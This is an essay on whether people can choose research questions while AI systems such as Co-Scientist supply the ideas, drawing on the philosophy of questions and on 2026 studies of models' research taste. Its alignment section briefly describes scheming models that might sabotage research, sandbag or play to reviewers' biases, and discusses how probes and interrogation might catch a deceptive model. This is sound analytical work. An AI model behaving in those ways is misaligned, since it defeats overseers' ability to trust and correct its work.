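# Can People Choose the Research Questions While AI Supplies the Ideas?

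## Who directs a research project when a model supplies the ideas

Scientists now use AI systems to propose hypotheses and experiments as well as to analyse data. With many of these systems, people decide what to find out, and a model suggests possible answers or ways of reaching them. Some researchers hope to organise AI alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend, in the same way. They want to draw on a model's speed and breadth of reading without giving up direction, meaning control over what a project is for and which question it pursues. It is hard to say whether this division of labour leaves people with direction, because whoever supplies the possible answers also helps shape the result.

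In July 2026 Anna Pertl, a doctoral student at the Whitehead Institute in Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked Co-Scientist, a Google system that generates scientific hypotheses, a question about MYC. This protein is out of control in most cancers, and researchers have tried for decades to attack it with little success. Overnight, the system went through more than 700 papers, produced 108 strategies against MYC and discarded 107 of them. The news site Infobae reported this, drawing on an article by Elie Dolgin published in *Nature* on September 24.

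The surviving strategy went against the laboratory's own thinking. Clusters of proteins called condensates help to switch the gene on, and one approach is to dissolve them. Co-Scientist instead proposed gluing them together until the DNA became unreadable. Pertl's supervisor, the biologist Richard Young, co-founded Dewpoint Therapeutics, which is developing an oral drug that breaks up MYC condensates. In April the company announced that the drug candidate had made solid tumours shrink or stop growing in preclinical models (Dewpoint Therapeutics, 2026). Pertl's colleague Kalon Overholt said that the group had never thought of anything like the gluing idea.

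Before the system produced its 108 strategies, Pertl and Overholt spent almost an hour correcting it. It had treated the condensates as the drug instead of the target, and had assumed that they always activate genes, when some do the opposite. Without those corrections, according to Infobae, the strategies would have addressed a problem that does not exist. Weeks later, Pertl repeated the request with the deadlines and budget of a doctorate added, and the system returned no viable hypothesis.

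Pertl chose the question, and she and Overholt made sure the system worked on the question they meant. Co-Scientist produced the candidate ideas (the proposed hypotheses, methods or approaches for answering a question) and did nearly all of the rejecting. The option set, meaning the candidates that reach the person who decides, contained one idea unless Pertl went back through the rejected ones.

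The rerun is harder to interpret. Pertl supplied the new limits, so one could read the empty list as a sign of how much power the person asking holds. One could also say that the first run lacked limits that turned out to matter a great deal, and left her with an idea that a doctoral student could not afford to test. A single rerun cannot separate the effect of the limits from ordinary variation between runs.

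*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system gets from the question to the shortlist. A scientist writes a research goal in ordinary language and can add desired attributes, constraints and their own hypotheses. By default, the system then requires its hypotheses to be plausible, novel, testable and safe. Cost is not a default criterion, which may explain why it made a difference only after Pertl added it.

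A group of agents does the sorting, each of them the same underlying model in a different role. According to Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026), the page that announced the system's release, one agent proposes "initial focus areas" along with hypotheses, and another reviews the hypotheses for correctness and novelty. A ranking agent runs a tournament that compares hypotheses in pairs, sometimes through simulated debates, and scores them on the Elo scale used in chess. Other agents refine the top-ranked hypotheses and write the final proposal that the scientist reads. By proposing focus areas, the system also makes a first attempt at deciding where to look within a research goal, which is often broad enough to require that choice.

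How closely this filter matches what experts would have picked is uncertain. Gottweis and colleagues asked biomedical experts to rank the outputs of four AI systems on 11 research goals that the experts had written themselves. Co-Scientist did best, with an average rank of 2.36 on a scale from 1 (most preferred) to 4 (least preferred), only slightly better than the 2.5 expected from random ranking. The tournament scores seemed to agree with the experts' preferences, though Gottweis and colleagues say that the evaluations were too small for reliable conclusions. The experts also compared the systems with one another, not the hypotheses that a run keeps with those it discards, so the result is little help in judging the fate of Pertl's 107.

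### The stages of a project

A research project involves choices at several points, and "people choose the question" covers only one or two of them. A useful comparison with Co-Scientist is a system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, described in The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn*. The Chalmers researchers assembled about 60,000 structured facts about brewer's yeast. A program searched these facts for logical rules, which were combined with measurements of the yeast's metabolism to produce 1,933 candidate hypotheses involving 16 amino acids. The researchers selected hypotheses involving five of the amino acids. A language model then helped design the experiments, and robots did much of the physical work.

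| Stage | The choice | With Co-Scientist | In the Chalmers laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | The broad field or problem | Scientists | Researchers |
| Research question | A specific thing to find out, stated so that one can tell what would answer it | Scientists, in a written goal; the system proposes focus areas within it | Researchers set the boundaries; the system picks out questions inside them |
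| Candidate ideas | Which hypotheses, methods or approaches to consider | Agents generate and rank them; scientists can add their own | The system generates them; researchers select |
| Experiment | What to test, and how | The system drafts protocols; scientists set priorities for laboratory work | The system designs tests with a language model's help; robots do much of the work |
| Interpretation | What the results mean | Scientists | The system analyses results and refines later questions; researchers judge the findings |
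| Reporting | Which findings to publish, and how | Scientists | Researchers |

People usually control the research area and the published report, but their control over the steps in between varies. In the Chalmers laboratory, even the research question comes partly from the system. Ievgeniia Tiukova, one of the researchers, credits it with identifying "promising biological questions". Because results shape later questions, the people who set the boundaries at the start have less control over the project's questions after several rounds than in the first.

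Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, gives people a different choice. She envisages research in which AI continuously reviews hypotheses against incoming results and scientists choose which experiments to pursue. That choice matters in biomedicine because biological tests are slow and expensive, and most candidates will never get one. In mathematics or program search, a computer can check candidates almost as fast as it produces them, so nobody has to choose among them in advance. But AI would also maintain the record linking each result to the hypothesis behind it, and scientists would use that record to help choose their next experiment.

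Because of these differences, the usual assurance that a scientist will always be in the loop is less informative than it sounds. Both teams gave this assurance, according to a Nature Asia press summary, when *Nature* published the Co-Scientist paper in May 2026 together with a paper on Robin, another multi-agent system. It covers a scientist who writes the question as well as one who approves a protocol for somebody else's question.

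### Why the matter arises in AI safety

In cancer research, a badly chosen question wastes money and time, but experiments usually reveal the mistake eventually. Experiments are less likely to reveal such a mistake in alignment research. Alignment research is also unusual because the model supplying the ideas may be the same kind of system as those being studied.

In a 2025 essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Joe Carlsmith argues for automating alignment research anyway. AI labour may greatly speed up the development of more capable AI. If safety work still depends on human researchers, who are slow and few, it will fall behind unless developers hold capabilities back, and Carlsmith worries about how much restraint anyone will achieve. The alternative is to aim first for what the essay, following Jan Leike, calls an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an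 AI that safely performs all the cognitive tasks of alignment research at least as well as top human experts. Building one should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, since an aligned superintelligence would qualify as one. So if people could build an aligned superintelligence unaided, they could also build an alignment MVP and let it help with the rest.

Some who share this hope want the AI systems doing the research to be corrigible, which means that they accept correction, redirection and shutdown by the people responsible for them. People would keep control of the direction, and the systems would supply the labour and most of the ideas. Corrigibility would help a lot, but although a corrigible system changes course when told to, someone still has to notice that a change is needed and know what other courses there are.

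Carlsmith distinguishes the alignment MVP from "hand-off", the point at which people no longer play a meaningful role in ensuring the safety or quality of the research. An alignment MVP does not require hand-off. People might evaluate the work as it appears and step in only when they find a problem. This would preserve a check on quality but would not by itself let people choose the questions, since reviewers can stop bad work without deciding what to study.

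Carlsmith's main concern in the essay is whether people can evaluate the work well enough. Some tasks have a metric to improve, such as how well a model predicts text. Experimental science mostly lacks such a metric, but repeated experiments expose mistakes, and people have a fairly strong record of judging it. Carlsmith puts much alignment research in this group and is correspondingly optimistic about automating it. By contrast, people evaluate conceptual research mainly by thinking and arguing, and their disagreements can last indefinitely. This research includes developing alignment approaches that nobody can yet test, identifying threats and setting overall strategy. Here a model could play to its reviewers' biases or produce work that they do not know how to assess. A scheming model, one that covertly seeks power for its own ends, could sabotage the research or withhold its best efforts.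 Carlsmith proposes automating experimental research first, then using it to test and improve the methods for evaluating conceptual research.

Choosing research questions belongs partly to normal science and partly to conceptual research. Carlsmith treats "what would be a productive new experiment to try?" as one of the fuzzy but manageable judgements of normal science, but he lists setting strategy and prioritizing between whole projects among the uses of conceptual research. People are least able to check a model's choices about strategy and priorities, which is a good reason for people to make those choices themselves. They may not choose well, though, since, as Carlsmith points out, people already disagree about which existing alignment research is good.

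### Three meanings of "separable"

Much in the MYC case supports the view that people keep direction of a project by choosing. Pertl picked the problem. She and Overholt caught the mistakes that would have ruined the run, and they were free not to pursue the one idea that came out of it. In the laboratory tests of Co-Scientist, expert scientists guided the system and decided which experiments came first. Google DeepMind states that users are responsible for any decisions they make with the system's outputs. The arrangement is not new, either. A professor who sets a student a problem and later approves one of the student's plans still directs the project, even if every idea in it is the student's. On this view, the fact that the gluing idea surprised everyone counts in favour of the arrangement, because a collaborator who offers only ideas people have already had is not much use.

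The opposing view is that most of the decisions about the project's direction had been made before Pertl woke up. A tournament between agents had cut 108 strategies to one, using criteria that Google's developers had largely set in advance, and she had taken no part in the comparisons. Even if she was responsible for the decision, she could not weigh alternatives she never saw. The comparison with the professor is also weak in one respect, because a professor usually knows the field well enough to notice what the student has left out. Pertl and Overholt could correct the errors about condensates because they could see them and knew the biology, but an omission is much harder to catch.

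Part of the disagreement comes from the word "separable". The claim that choosing questions is separable from supplying ideas can be about logic, skill or control.

As a claim about logic, it means that one can state a question separately from its possible answers. Pertl's question seems to meet this condition, since she wrote it before she saw any of the strategies. But the wording of a question can rule out some answers. If she had asked how best to dissolve the condensates, she would have excluded the idea of gluing them and had no reason to notice. Another of Co-Scientist's trials raises a similar doubt. Researchers asked the system how certain mobile pieces of bacterial DNA, called cf-PICIs, came to exist in many species. The system independently proposed the answer they had already found but not published, which is that the elements interact with the tails of different phages, the viruses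 that infect bacteria, and so reach a wider range of hosts. The match is impressive, but people who already know the answer may be able to frame a better question.

As a claim about skill, it means that choosing well is a different ability from proposing well. If so, someone with few ideas of their own could still direct a project capably, and a model that produces many ideas might judge them poorly. But if research taste, the skill of judging what is worth pursuing, comes from having and testing one's own ideas, then people who leave the ideas to models may gradually lose the ability to choose. Infobae relays a similar worry from the *Nature* report, that judging an AI-generated idea may take more expertise than ever, just as students get fewer chances to acquire it.

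The claim about control involves a proposer, who supplies the options, and a chooser, who picks from them. Control is separable from supplying the ideas if the chooser can determine where the project goes even though every option comes from the proposer. Agenda-setting power, the influence a party gains by deciding which options are considered, counts against this separation.

One of these claims can be true without the others. A scientist might state a question clearly and have excellent taste, yet still be limited to the ideas the model offers. Another might need the model's help even to frame the question, yet still control the project because she can reject all the model's ideas, ask for new ones, or pursue her own.

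## Whether a question can be fixed before its possible answers

The claim that a question comes logically before its answers is stronger than the claim that someone wrote it down before reading any. It requires that the question's meaning not depend on which answers later turn up, so that a person or model can supply answers without changing the question. Logicians and linguists have studied how questions relate to answers since the 1950s, and one of their most influential accounts seems at first to count against this stronger claim.

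### Questions as sets of answers

In 1958 the philosopher Charles Hamblin proposed three postulates: an answer to a question is a sentence or statement, the possible answers form an exhaustive set of mutually exclusive possibilities, and to know what a question means is to know what counts as an answer to it. In *Questions*, Groenendijk and Stokhof (2011) draw from these postulates the view that a question is a partition of all the ways the world might be into groups that do not overlap, with one complete answer for each group.

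Suppose a researcher asks which of two drugs, A and B, shrinks a tumour. There are four possibilities: both drugs do, only A does, only B does, or neither does. If W is the set of all the ways things might be, the question is a division of W into four non-overlapping subsets, one for each possibility. "Only A does" picks out one subset and is a complete answer. "A does" rules out two of the four and is a partial answer. The narrower question of whether A shrinks the tumour divides W into two subsets, and each of the original four lies wholly inside one of them. In Groenendijk and Stokhof's terms, the question about both drugs entails the question about A, because any complete answer to the first also answers the second.

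The argument against separation takes this view as its first premise. If a question is defined by its division into possible answers, then a different set of answers makes a different question. The second premise is that whoever proposes the candidate ideas supplies some or all of that set, and so supplies part of the question. On this reasoning, a researcher who asks which drugs shrink the tumour and hears only about drug A ends up asking whether A works, without having chosen that question.

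The second premise is the weak one because it confuses the possible answers, which make up the question, with the candidates that somebody happens to mention. Hamblin's third postulate requires only that the asker know what would count as an answer. As Groenendijk and Stokhof point out, the asker need not know which answer is true, just as one can understand a sentence without knowing whether it is true.

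People can also sometimes ask a question without listing its possible answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* distinguishes whether-questions, which present a finite number of answers in their wording, from which-questions, which may have infinitely many. "Does Jones live in Italy, in Spain, or in Germany?" is a whether-question, so whoever chooses the countries also chooses the question. "What is the smallest prime number greater than 12?" lists no answers, so someone can propose 13, which is right, or 17, which is wrong, without changing the question.

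Manfred Krifka's theory, which the encyclopedia also describes, treats the question "Which student called?" as a pair made up of a property (having called) and a range (the students). An asker who has settled both has settled the question before hearing any names. If a proposer then offers a teacher's name, the asker can see that it falls outside the range. The argument against separation therefore works only for askers who have no independent way to recognise an answer and learn what counts as one from the candidates offered.

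Groenendijk and Stokhof also raise a doubt about their own assumption that each question has exactly one complete true answer in any given situation. "Where can I buy an Italian newspaper?" seems to have several equally good answers. Research questions that begin "How could we ...?" are often like this. Pertl's question about MYC was one, since any of the 108 strategies would have answered it if it worked. Even if such a question is worded perfectly, the answerer still decides which acceptable answer to give.

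### The alternatives behind a why-question

The wording of a why-question often doesn't show what would count as an answer. Bas van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatics of Explanation*, gives the example "Why did Adam eat the apple?" This could mean why he ate the apple rather than some other fruit in the garden, or why he ate it rather than handing it back to Eve. "Because he was hungry" answers only the second question. Van Fraassen calls the set of alternatives the asker has in mind the contrast class, and he credits the point to unpublished work by Bengt Hansson and later work by Alan Garfinkel and Jon Dorling.

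Garfinkel uses the example of the bank robber Willie Sutton. In the story, which is probably apocryphal, a priest asks Sutton why he robs banks, and Sutton replies, "Because that's where the money is." The priest wants to know why Sutton robs banks instead of living honestly, but Sutton explains why he robs banks instead of other places.

Sutton's reply was true and fitted the priest's wording, but it answered a different question. The priest would notice, because it is obvious what a priest would want to ask a robber. On an unfamiliar subject, the switch could easily go unnoticed. The question "Why did the model give a false answer?" has the same ambiguity. If it means why the model didn't give the true answer, the explanation may be a gap in what the model learned. If it means why the model didn't answer "I don't know", the explanation may be that training rewarded guessing. If it means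 why the model gave this false answer rather than another, the explanation may be a common error in the training data. These explanations call for different experiments.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a why-question has three parts on van Fraassen's full account. P is the fact to be explained. X is the contrast class, which contains P and its rivals, and P is its only true member. R is the relevance relation, which determines the kind of reason wanted, such as a cause, a purpose or a motive. An answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A". No particular why-question exists until somebody specifies X.

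This makes a question depend on a set of alternatives, but the members of X are alternatives to the fact, not possible explanations of it, which belong in the place of A. It therefore doesn't support the argument against separation, though it is easy to read it that way. The priest could have added "when you might have earned an honest living" without any theory of Sutton's motives. An asker has to specify more than the bare words suggest, but can specify all of it before anyone proposes an explanation.

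In practice, people who ask a question leave much of it open, especially the relation of relevance. Van Fraassen takes an example from the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson, in which several people explain a death on the road. A physician cites multiple haemorrhage, a barrister the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder a defect in the brakes, and a civic planner the tall shrubbery at the turning. These explanations can't simply be combined, because the planner treats the state of the car as given and asks what else could have prevented the death, while the carriage-builder treats the road as given. An investigator who asks only for "the cause" lets whoever replies choose what to treat as given.

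Choosing a good contrast can also take some knowledge of the answers. Another of van Fraassen's cases concerns paresis, a disease that develops in some people with untreated syphilis. A mother asks why her eldest son has it and his brothers do not, and the answer is that he had syphilis. Suppose the other members of his country club all had untreated syphilis too, but none of them has paresis. The question of why he has it and they do not has no known answer. Only someone who already knows something about the causes of paresis can tell that the mother's question is more promising to investigate. That knowledge might come from a model, a textbook or the asker's own work.

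### Problems that take shape during the work

In 1973 the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber went further, arguing that the information needed to understand a social policy problem depends on one's idea for solving it. Someone who traces poverty to a lack of skills already has training in mind as the remedy, and will collect different facts from someone who traces it to a weak regional economy. If Rittel and Webber are right, people cannot write a neutral statement of such a problem and then ask someone else for ideas.

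In the same year Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, gave a calmer account of similar problems. *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (Simon, 1973) lists six features of a well-structured problem. One is a definite test for any proposed solution that can be applied mechanically. Another is a problem space, a representation that covers the starting point, the goal and every state the solver might consider. The other four concern the moves available, the knowledge the solver may pick up, how accurately the representation reflects the real world, and whether all this takes a practicable amount of computation. Hardly any real problem has all six. Simon says it is only a slight exaggeration to claim that there are no well-structured problems, only ill-structured ones that somebody has formalised.

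Simon's main example is an architect designing a house. The client mentions some needs and a budget, but these are not enough to judge a finished design. The architect gives the problem structure piece by piece. When considering the heating, for instance, the architect thinks of the indoor temperature to maintain and the coldest weather to expect, and these become requirements. At any moment the architect is working on a fairly well-structured problem, although the project as a whole remains ill structured.

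Simon's account agrees with Rittel and Webber's that the problem becomes clearer as the solution develops. Simon concludes that this calls for no special kind of thinking, and that AI systems could solve ill-structured problems by alternating between ordinary problem solving and retrieval from memory. His account is more encouraging about what machines can do than about whether the client can direct the work, because in his example of house design the requirements come from the architect's memory and reference books, not the client's. He remarks that the more distinguished the architect, the less anyone expects the client to provide the constraints. The order of work also matters, since an architect who designs the facade before the floor plan will produce a different kind of house from one who starts with the rooms, even if neither has stated a preference about style.

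In Simon's other example, an account of how the British navy designed a battleship, the client decides more. The Sea Lords first specify the speed, armour and offensive power they want. Naval constructors return with several provisional schemes and their likely costs, and the Sea Lords agree on a general design. About fourteen departments then add their own requirements and bargain over conflicts, and the finished design goes to the Board for approval. The Sea Lords define the ship twice, and the second definition is better because they have seen possible answers. But the constructors' schemes also influence what the Sea Lords ask for.

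Solving a problem can still be hard after it has been stated. Some critics of early AI claimed that the real problem solving happens when a person gives a problem its structure, before any program begins. Simon and his collaborator Allen Newell replied that, if so, only the first of a series of similar tasks would be a problem for anyone, since the structure would carry over to the rest. But in a book of chess puzzles, the later ones can still be hard to solve even though they share the structure of the first.

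### Narrower questions inside an approach

The regress argument applies even when people have stated their question well. Researchers seldom answer a large question directly. They answer narrower ones and infer an answer to the large one. An approach consists largely of these narrower questions, so whoever proposes it is also choosing what to ask one level down. Each narrower question needs its own approach, which brings in still narrower questions, so a person who has chosen only the top question has made just one of many choices about what to ask.

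One way to answer "How can we detect deception in a model?" might be to probe the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it produces an output. A probe is a small classifier that learns from labelled examples, so somebody has to collect outputs that count as deceptive and others that count as honest. The question then becomes whether some pattern in the activations separates the two groups, and whether it still does so on new cases. This raises further questions, such as whether lies that a model tells on instruction resemble those it tells unprompted, and whether the pattern reflects an intention to mislead or only the falsity of the statement.

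Another proposal might be to ask the model follow-up questions and look for contradictions. The working question would then be whether a deceptive model can keep its answers consistent. Researchers would have to decide how long to question it and how to tell a deceptive model from a confused one.

These approaches could disagree about particular models. A model that misleads people by choosing which true things to mention might get past a probe trained on false statements. A model that tells a consistent lie might pass the interrogation, while an honest but muddled one fails it. Each approach includes a working definition of deception, and a researcher who approves the approach also accepts the definition, perhaps without noticing. In the language of partitions, the approach drew the line between the possibilities in which a model deceives and those in which it does not, which the original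 wording had left unclear.

It hardly matters who chooses the narrower questions if their answers together entail an answer to the wider one. Someone who commissions a bridge does not lose control of the project when the engineer decides which soil tests to run. In the deception example, though, getting from the narrower answers to the wider one requires an assumption, such as that instructed lies are representative of all lies, and the proposer chooses that assumption along with the approach.

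People could also settle the definition first, so that the regress doesn't change the question. They might say that a model deceives when it states something it represents as false in order to make a user believe it. They could then collect cases that meet the definition. Probing and interrogation would become rival methods for answering the same question, and people could compare them using a metric (a score fixed in advance). But nobody can simply observe what a model represents as false, so even collecting the cases takes judgement.

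In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, David Africa (2026) regards formalization, or turning a vague concern into a precise question that someone can work on, as the main bottleneck in alignment research. One example is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while pursuing other aims. Researchers would have to define it precisely enough to write a test and be confident that the test measures the right thing. Another is a model's "persona", which might be a dynamical attractor, a latent factor or a cluster in activation space. In three of the five research agendas that Africa considers, researchers explicitly acknowledge that they have not found the right precise questions.

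Africa expects AI to help by generating, say, 20 possible formalizations for a person to evaluate. The gain might be roughly a factor of two, with no step change within 18 months of March 2026. The forecast rests mostly on researchers' impressions, and Africa calls the quantitative evidence thin. But the distinction behind it is sound, because making a question precise does not show whether it is the right question.

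Africa's proposal also complicates the division of labour. When a model generates 20 formalizations, it produces 20 versions of the question, and the person choosing among them needs some grasp of the original concern to judge them. That grasp may be too vague to count as a question on Hamblin's account, since the person cannot yet say what would answer it. But people often recognise that a proposed test misses what worried them, even when they could not have written a better one. They are less likely to notice a concern that is absent from all 20 versions.

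### A test from mathematics

Mathematics provides the best evidence that people can fix a question and leave every idea to a machine. On December 2, 2026, Anthropic posted a proof by one of its models that settles the invariant subspace problem, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* on the blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras*. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some nontrivial closed subspace into itself. Roughly, it asks whether every well-behaved transformation of an infinite-dimensional version of ordinary geometric space keeps some smaller part of that space, other than zero alone, within itself. The model found a counterexample, so the answer is no, and a formal version of the proof passed computer proof checkers. Mathematicians had posed the problem decades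 earlier, and the proof answers it as they stated it.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis is an even clearer case. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving up to three of the variables. The hypothesis was that for some constant δ > 0, no algorithm can solve every case in time 2^(δn), so refuting it requires showing that for every δ > 0, some algorithm can. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted it with a machine-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic published its own refutation, based on an algorithm that one of its models had found, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026). All of these proofs addressed the same statement, though their arguments differed.

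The partition account fits these cases only after an adjustment. A mathematical truth holds in every possible world, so a mathematical question does not divide the possible worlds. On the adjusted account, each problem divides the possibilities that mathematicians could not yet rule out into two groups, and people had specified that division before any model proposed a proof.

The regress also occurs in mathematics, but there it does not change the original question. A model searching for a proof chooses many subquestions, such as which lemmas to try, and a proof checker then verifies every step up to the theorem. If people have confirmed that the formal statement matches what they meant, a poor choice of lemma can waste effort but cannot change what the proof establishes.

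Simon had already seen that a problem can have a definite test while the search for a solution remains open. Theorem proving has the first of the six features because a mechanical checker can test any proposed proof. But it often lacks another, because the knowledge a solver might use doesn't all fit in a space defined in advance. A solver may use an analogy with a different theorem, or reason about the logical system from outside it, and the checker can still test the resulting proof in the same way. Simon observes that ingenuity generally requires going outside the defined space like this.

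Even here, earlier answers helped to form the question. The words "separable" and "infinite-dimensional" in the invariant subspace problem exclude cases where mathematicians can fairly easily prove the answer is yes. Solving those cases let people state the remaining, hard part exactly. Famous open problems are also an unusual sample, since a problem can hardly stay famous for decades if experts disagree about what would solve it. People had made both of these problems precise long before any AI system worked on them, so the results show little about formalization, the step Africa considers the bottleneck.

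A question is therefore logically separate from its possible answers when people can say in advance what would settle it and can check a proposed answer without relying on the proposer's standard of success. Many empirical questions come close, such as whether a given compound shrinks a given tumour. The separation is weaker when the standard of success comes with the proposed approach, as it does in much of what Carlsmith calls conceptual research. If people ask a model how to detect deception before they have settled what would count as detecting it, they leave part of the question for the model to define.

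## Whether choosing good questions is a different skill from producing ideas

People who can state a question without knowing its possible answers still have to pick a question worth answering. Whether they can do this well without being good at proposing ideas depends partly on what research taste consists of.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) divides research taste into three parts: picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results. People who choose the research question mainly need to be good at picking problems, while a model that supplies the ideas mainly needs to be good at designing experiments. The model also interprets results whenever it decides which ideas to drop.

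In 2026 several groups measured one or more of these parts in language models. Models are convenient to test because researchers can give the same model a fixed problem, ask it to find its own problem, or have it judge other proposals. If a model does well at one of these tasks and badly at another, the abilities can be separate in a machine. They may still be closely connected in people, who learn differently.

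### Designing experiments for a problem someone else chose

Jaffe and Sherburn gave models eight problems from AI research, such as selecting training data and modelling human preferences, each with a score to improve. The model being tested described experiments in words. A second model, the same one in every run, wrote the code, ran it on a single graphics processor and reported the results, so the tested models' programming skill didn't affect the comparison. Each run could use up to 40 hours of computing time.

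For comparison, 24 human experts worked under the same conditions, without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. At least two attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the expert baseline. Jaffe and Sherburn then compared how much computing time the model and the expert needed to reach the same score. If s is the final score of whichever run did worse, the compute multiplier is

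C_expert(s) / C_model(s),

where each C is the computing time that party used to reach s. If the expert finishes at a certain score after 40 hours and the model gets there in 20, the multiplier is 2.

The best of 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. GPT-4, released in 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. So on problems like these, the best model designs experiments more efficiently than good human researchers do. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that they didn't test whether it can pick a problem worth solving.

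The models also saw a score after every experiment, which helped them a great deal by showing whether they were getting closer. On four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score and told the models only that it existed. The multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four problems, neither drop is statistically significant, and the comparison is unfair to the models because the experts had been able to see the score. Both models built their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often used public data that resembled its guess about the hidden test, while Opus 4.5 mostly reused its training data and often got misleading results. To build a good test, a model has to work out what the problem is about, which brings it closer to choosing the question.

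AI seems to be worse at interpreting results than at designing experiments. In the runs that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human experts first measured how much the score varied when nothing had changed, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check for chance variation, although its multiplier was about 1.7.

*When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a comparison closer to everyday research. Anthropic looked through sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing, and found 129 moments when the researcher took a detour. It showed various Claude models the work up to that moment and had them propose a next step. Another Claude, which knew how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's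 was better. Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% of the time in April 2026.

Anthropic picked these moments because the researcher had gone astray, so they don't show that the newer model has better judgement than the researchers. They leave out the occasions when the researcher chose well and a model might have done worse. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence, since the human choices stayed the same while the models changed. But it still only concerns the next step in an investigation that a person had already decided to pursue. Anthropic still considers people better at choosing which problems matter.

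### Picking the problem

Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, let the models choose the question too. They asked 19 models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, to propose causal studies of American politics, each pairing an important question with a design that could answer it. Each model tried 15 times, which produced more than 260 usable proposals. As examples of good taste, they gave the models summaries of 22 papers by James Snyder, a leading political economist and one of Hall's former advisers.

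AI graders and doctoral candidates in American politics then compared the proposals with condensed versions of Snyder's papers, without knowing which was which. They judged which design would answer its own question more convincingly, and which study would teach more about something important, assuming nobody knew the answers yet. Hall and Myers call the test SnyderBench.

GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time. Almost all the leading models released since January 2026 have beaten Snyder on design, partly because they look for natural experiments, situations in which events have already separated otherwise similar cases. But the same models mostly lost to Snyder on the importance of their questions. A model can therefore design a better study than an expert and still choose a question that graders value less.

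The comparison was probably easier for the models on design than on questions. Many of Snyder's papers are decades old, so the models could draw on methods that became common later. The papers are also highly cited, so their questions had already proved interesting to other political scientists and were harder to beat than a random sample of published questions would have been.

A more basic difficulty is that the human graders showed no consistent agreement about which questions were better. Hall and Myers suggest that the models may have done poorly because they haven't yet learned what makes a political question important, or because there may be no stable quality to learn. They suggest that people might value a research question partly because another person asked it. That would not easily explain these results, though, because the graders didn't know which questions came from a person,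 unless they could tell from the writing.

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) came close to the opposite conclusion. They collected the literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas of computer science and had agents based on six language models use it to write more than 90,000 research proposals. They compared the proposals with papers that researchers published between January and August 2026. One language model summarised the problem, motivation, approach and research plan of each document, and another judged which parts matched. As a human baseline, Zhong and colleagues measured how often the 2026 papers matched one another.

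On average, the agents' ideas reached only 18% of that level. They matched human papers on the problem and the motivation much more often than on the approach or the plan. Zhong and colleagues concluded that the agents have more trouble deciding how to pursue a problem than knowing which one to work on.

Their own figures make that conclusion less secure. In machine learning systems, agents based on Llama 4 Scout and given no topic matched 7.1% of the human papers on the problem and 0.8% on the approach. But human papers also matched one another less often on the approach (4.0%) than on the problem (28.3%), because approaches are more specific. The agents therefore reached about a quarter of the human rate on problems and a fifth on approaches, a small difference. Agents based on DeepSeek-V4-Flash did fall further behind the human rate as the comparison moved from problems to plans.

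In automated research, the agents that best covered the community's problems had each received a topic, and the mix of topics followed that of the existing literature. Agents that chose freely worked on only 36 kinds of task, compared with 200 in the human papers. Many studies have also found that models' proposals cover a narrow range. The broad coverage by agents with assigned topics is therefore weaker evidence of their taste than it first appears.

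The two studies also use different standards for a good problem. In *IdeaTaste*, an agent does well if some researcher went on to publish on the same problem, even if the problem is minor. A student who has read the field's recent papers can list its recognised problems without knowing which ones matter. In SnyderBench, a question has to seem more important than one from a celebrated researcher's career.

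*IdeaTaste* is a stricter test of approaches than SnyderBench. An approach earns credit in *IdeaTaste* only if it resembles a published one, so a good approach that nobody has tried counts as a miss. In SnyderBench, a design can win even if nobody has ever used it.

To find out whether the misses were overlooked opportunities, Zhong and colleagues asked 11 reviewers to rate 96 proposals and 96 human papers without knowing which were which. The proposals averaged 58 out of 100 for presentation, against 62.5 for the papers, but only 50 for expected success, against 71. Proposals with no human counterpart scored lowest on expected success, at 47, so most of them probably weren't overlooked opportunities. However, the reviewers identified 86% of the proposals as AI-written, and their expectations may have affected the scores.

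The two studies also differ in their fields and models. A political scientist can judge much of a causal design on paper, while a new machine learning method may look sound and still fail when built. Zhong and colleagues used several small or inexpensive models, whereas the winning designs in SnyderBench came from the leading models of 2026, so Zhong and colleagues' results don't rule out that a stronger model would choose better approaches. Neither study gives good evidence that models can pick the most important problems.

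### Judging ideas that a model has written

If models write the proposals, people have to judge ideas they did not think of themselves. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this with AI safety research proposals. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals in response to 45 prompts, each describing a research concern. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals, with four researchers assigned to each prompt. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

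Baig and colleagues checked how often researchers in one pair preferred the same proposal as researchers in the other. Before any discussion, researchers in different pairs agreed 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. The results also depended on how confident the researchers felt.

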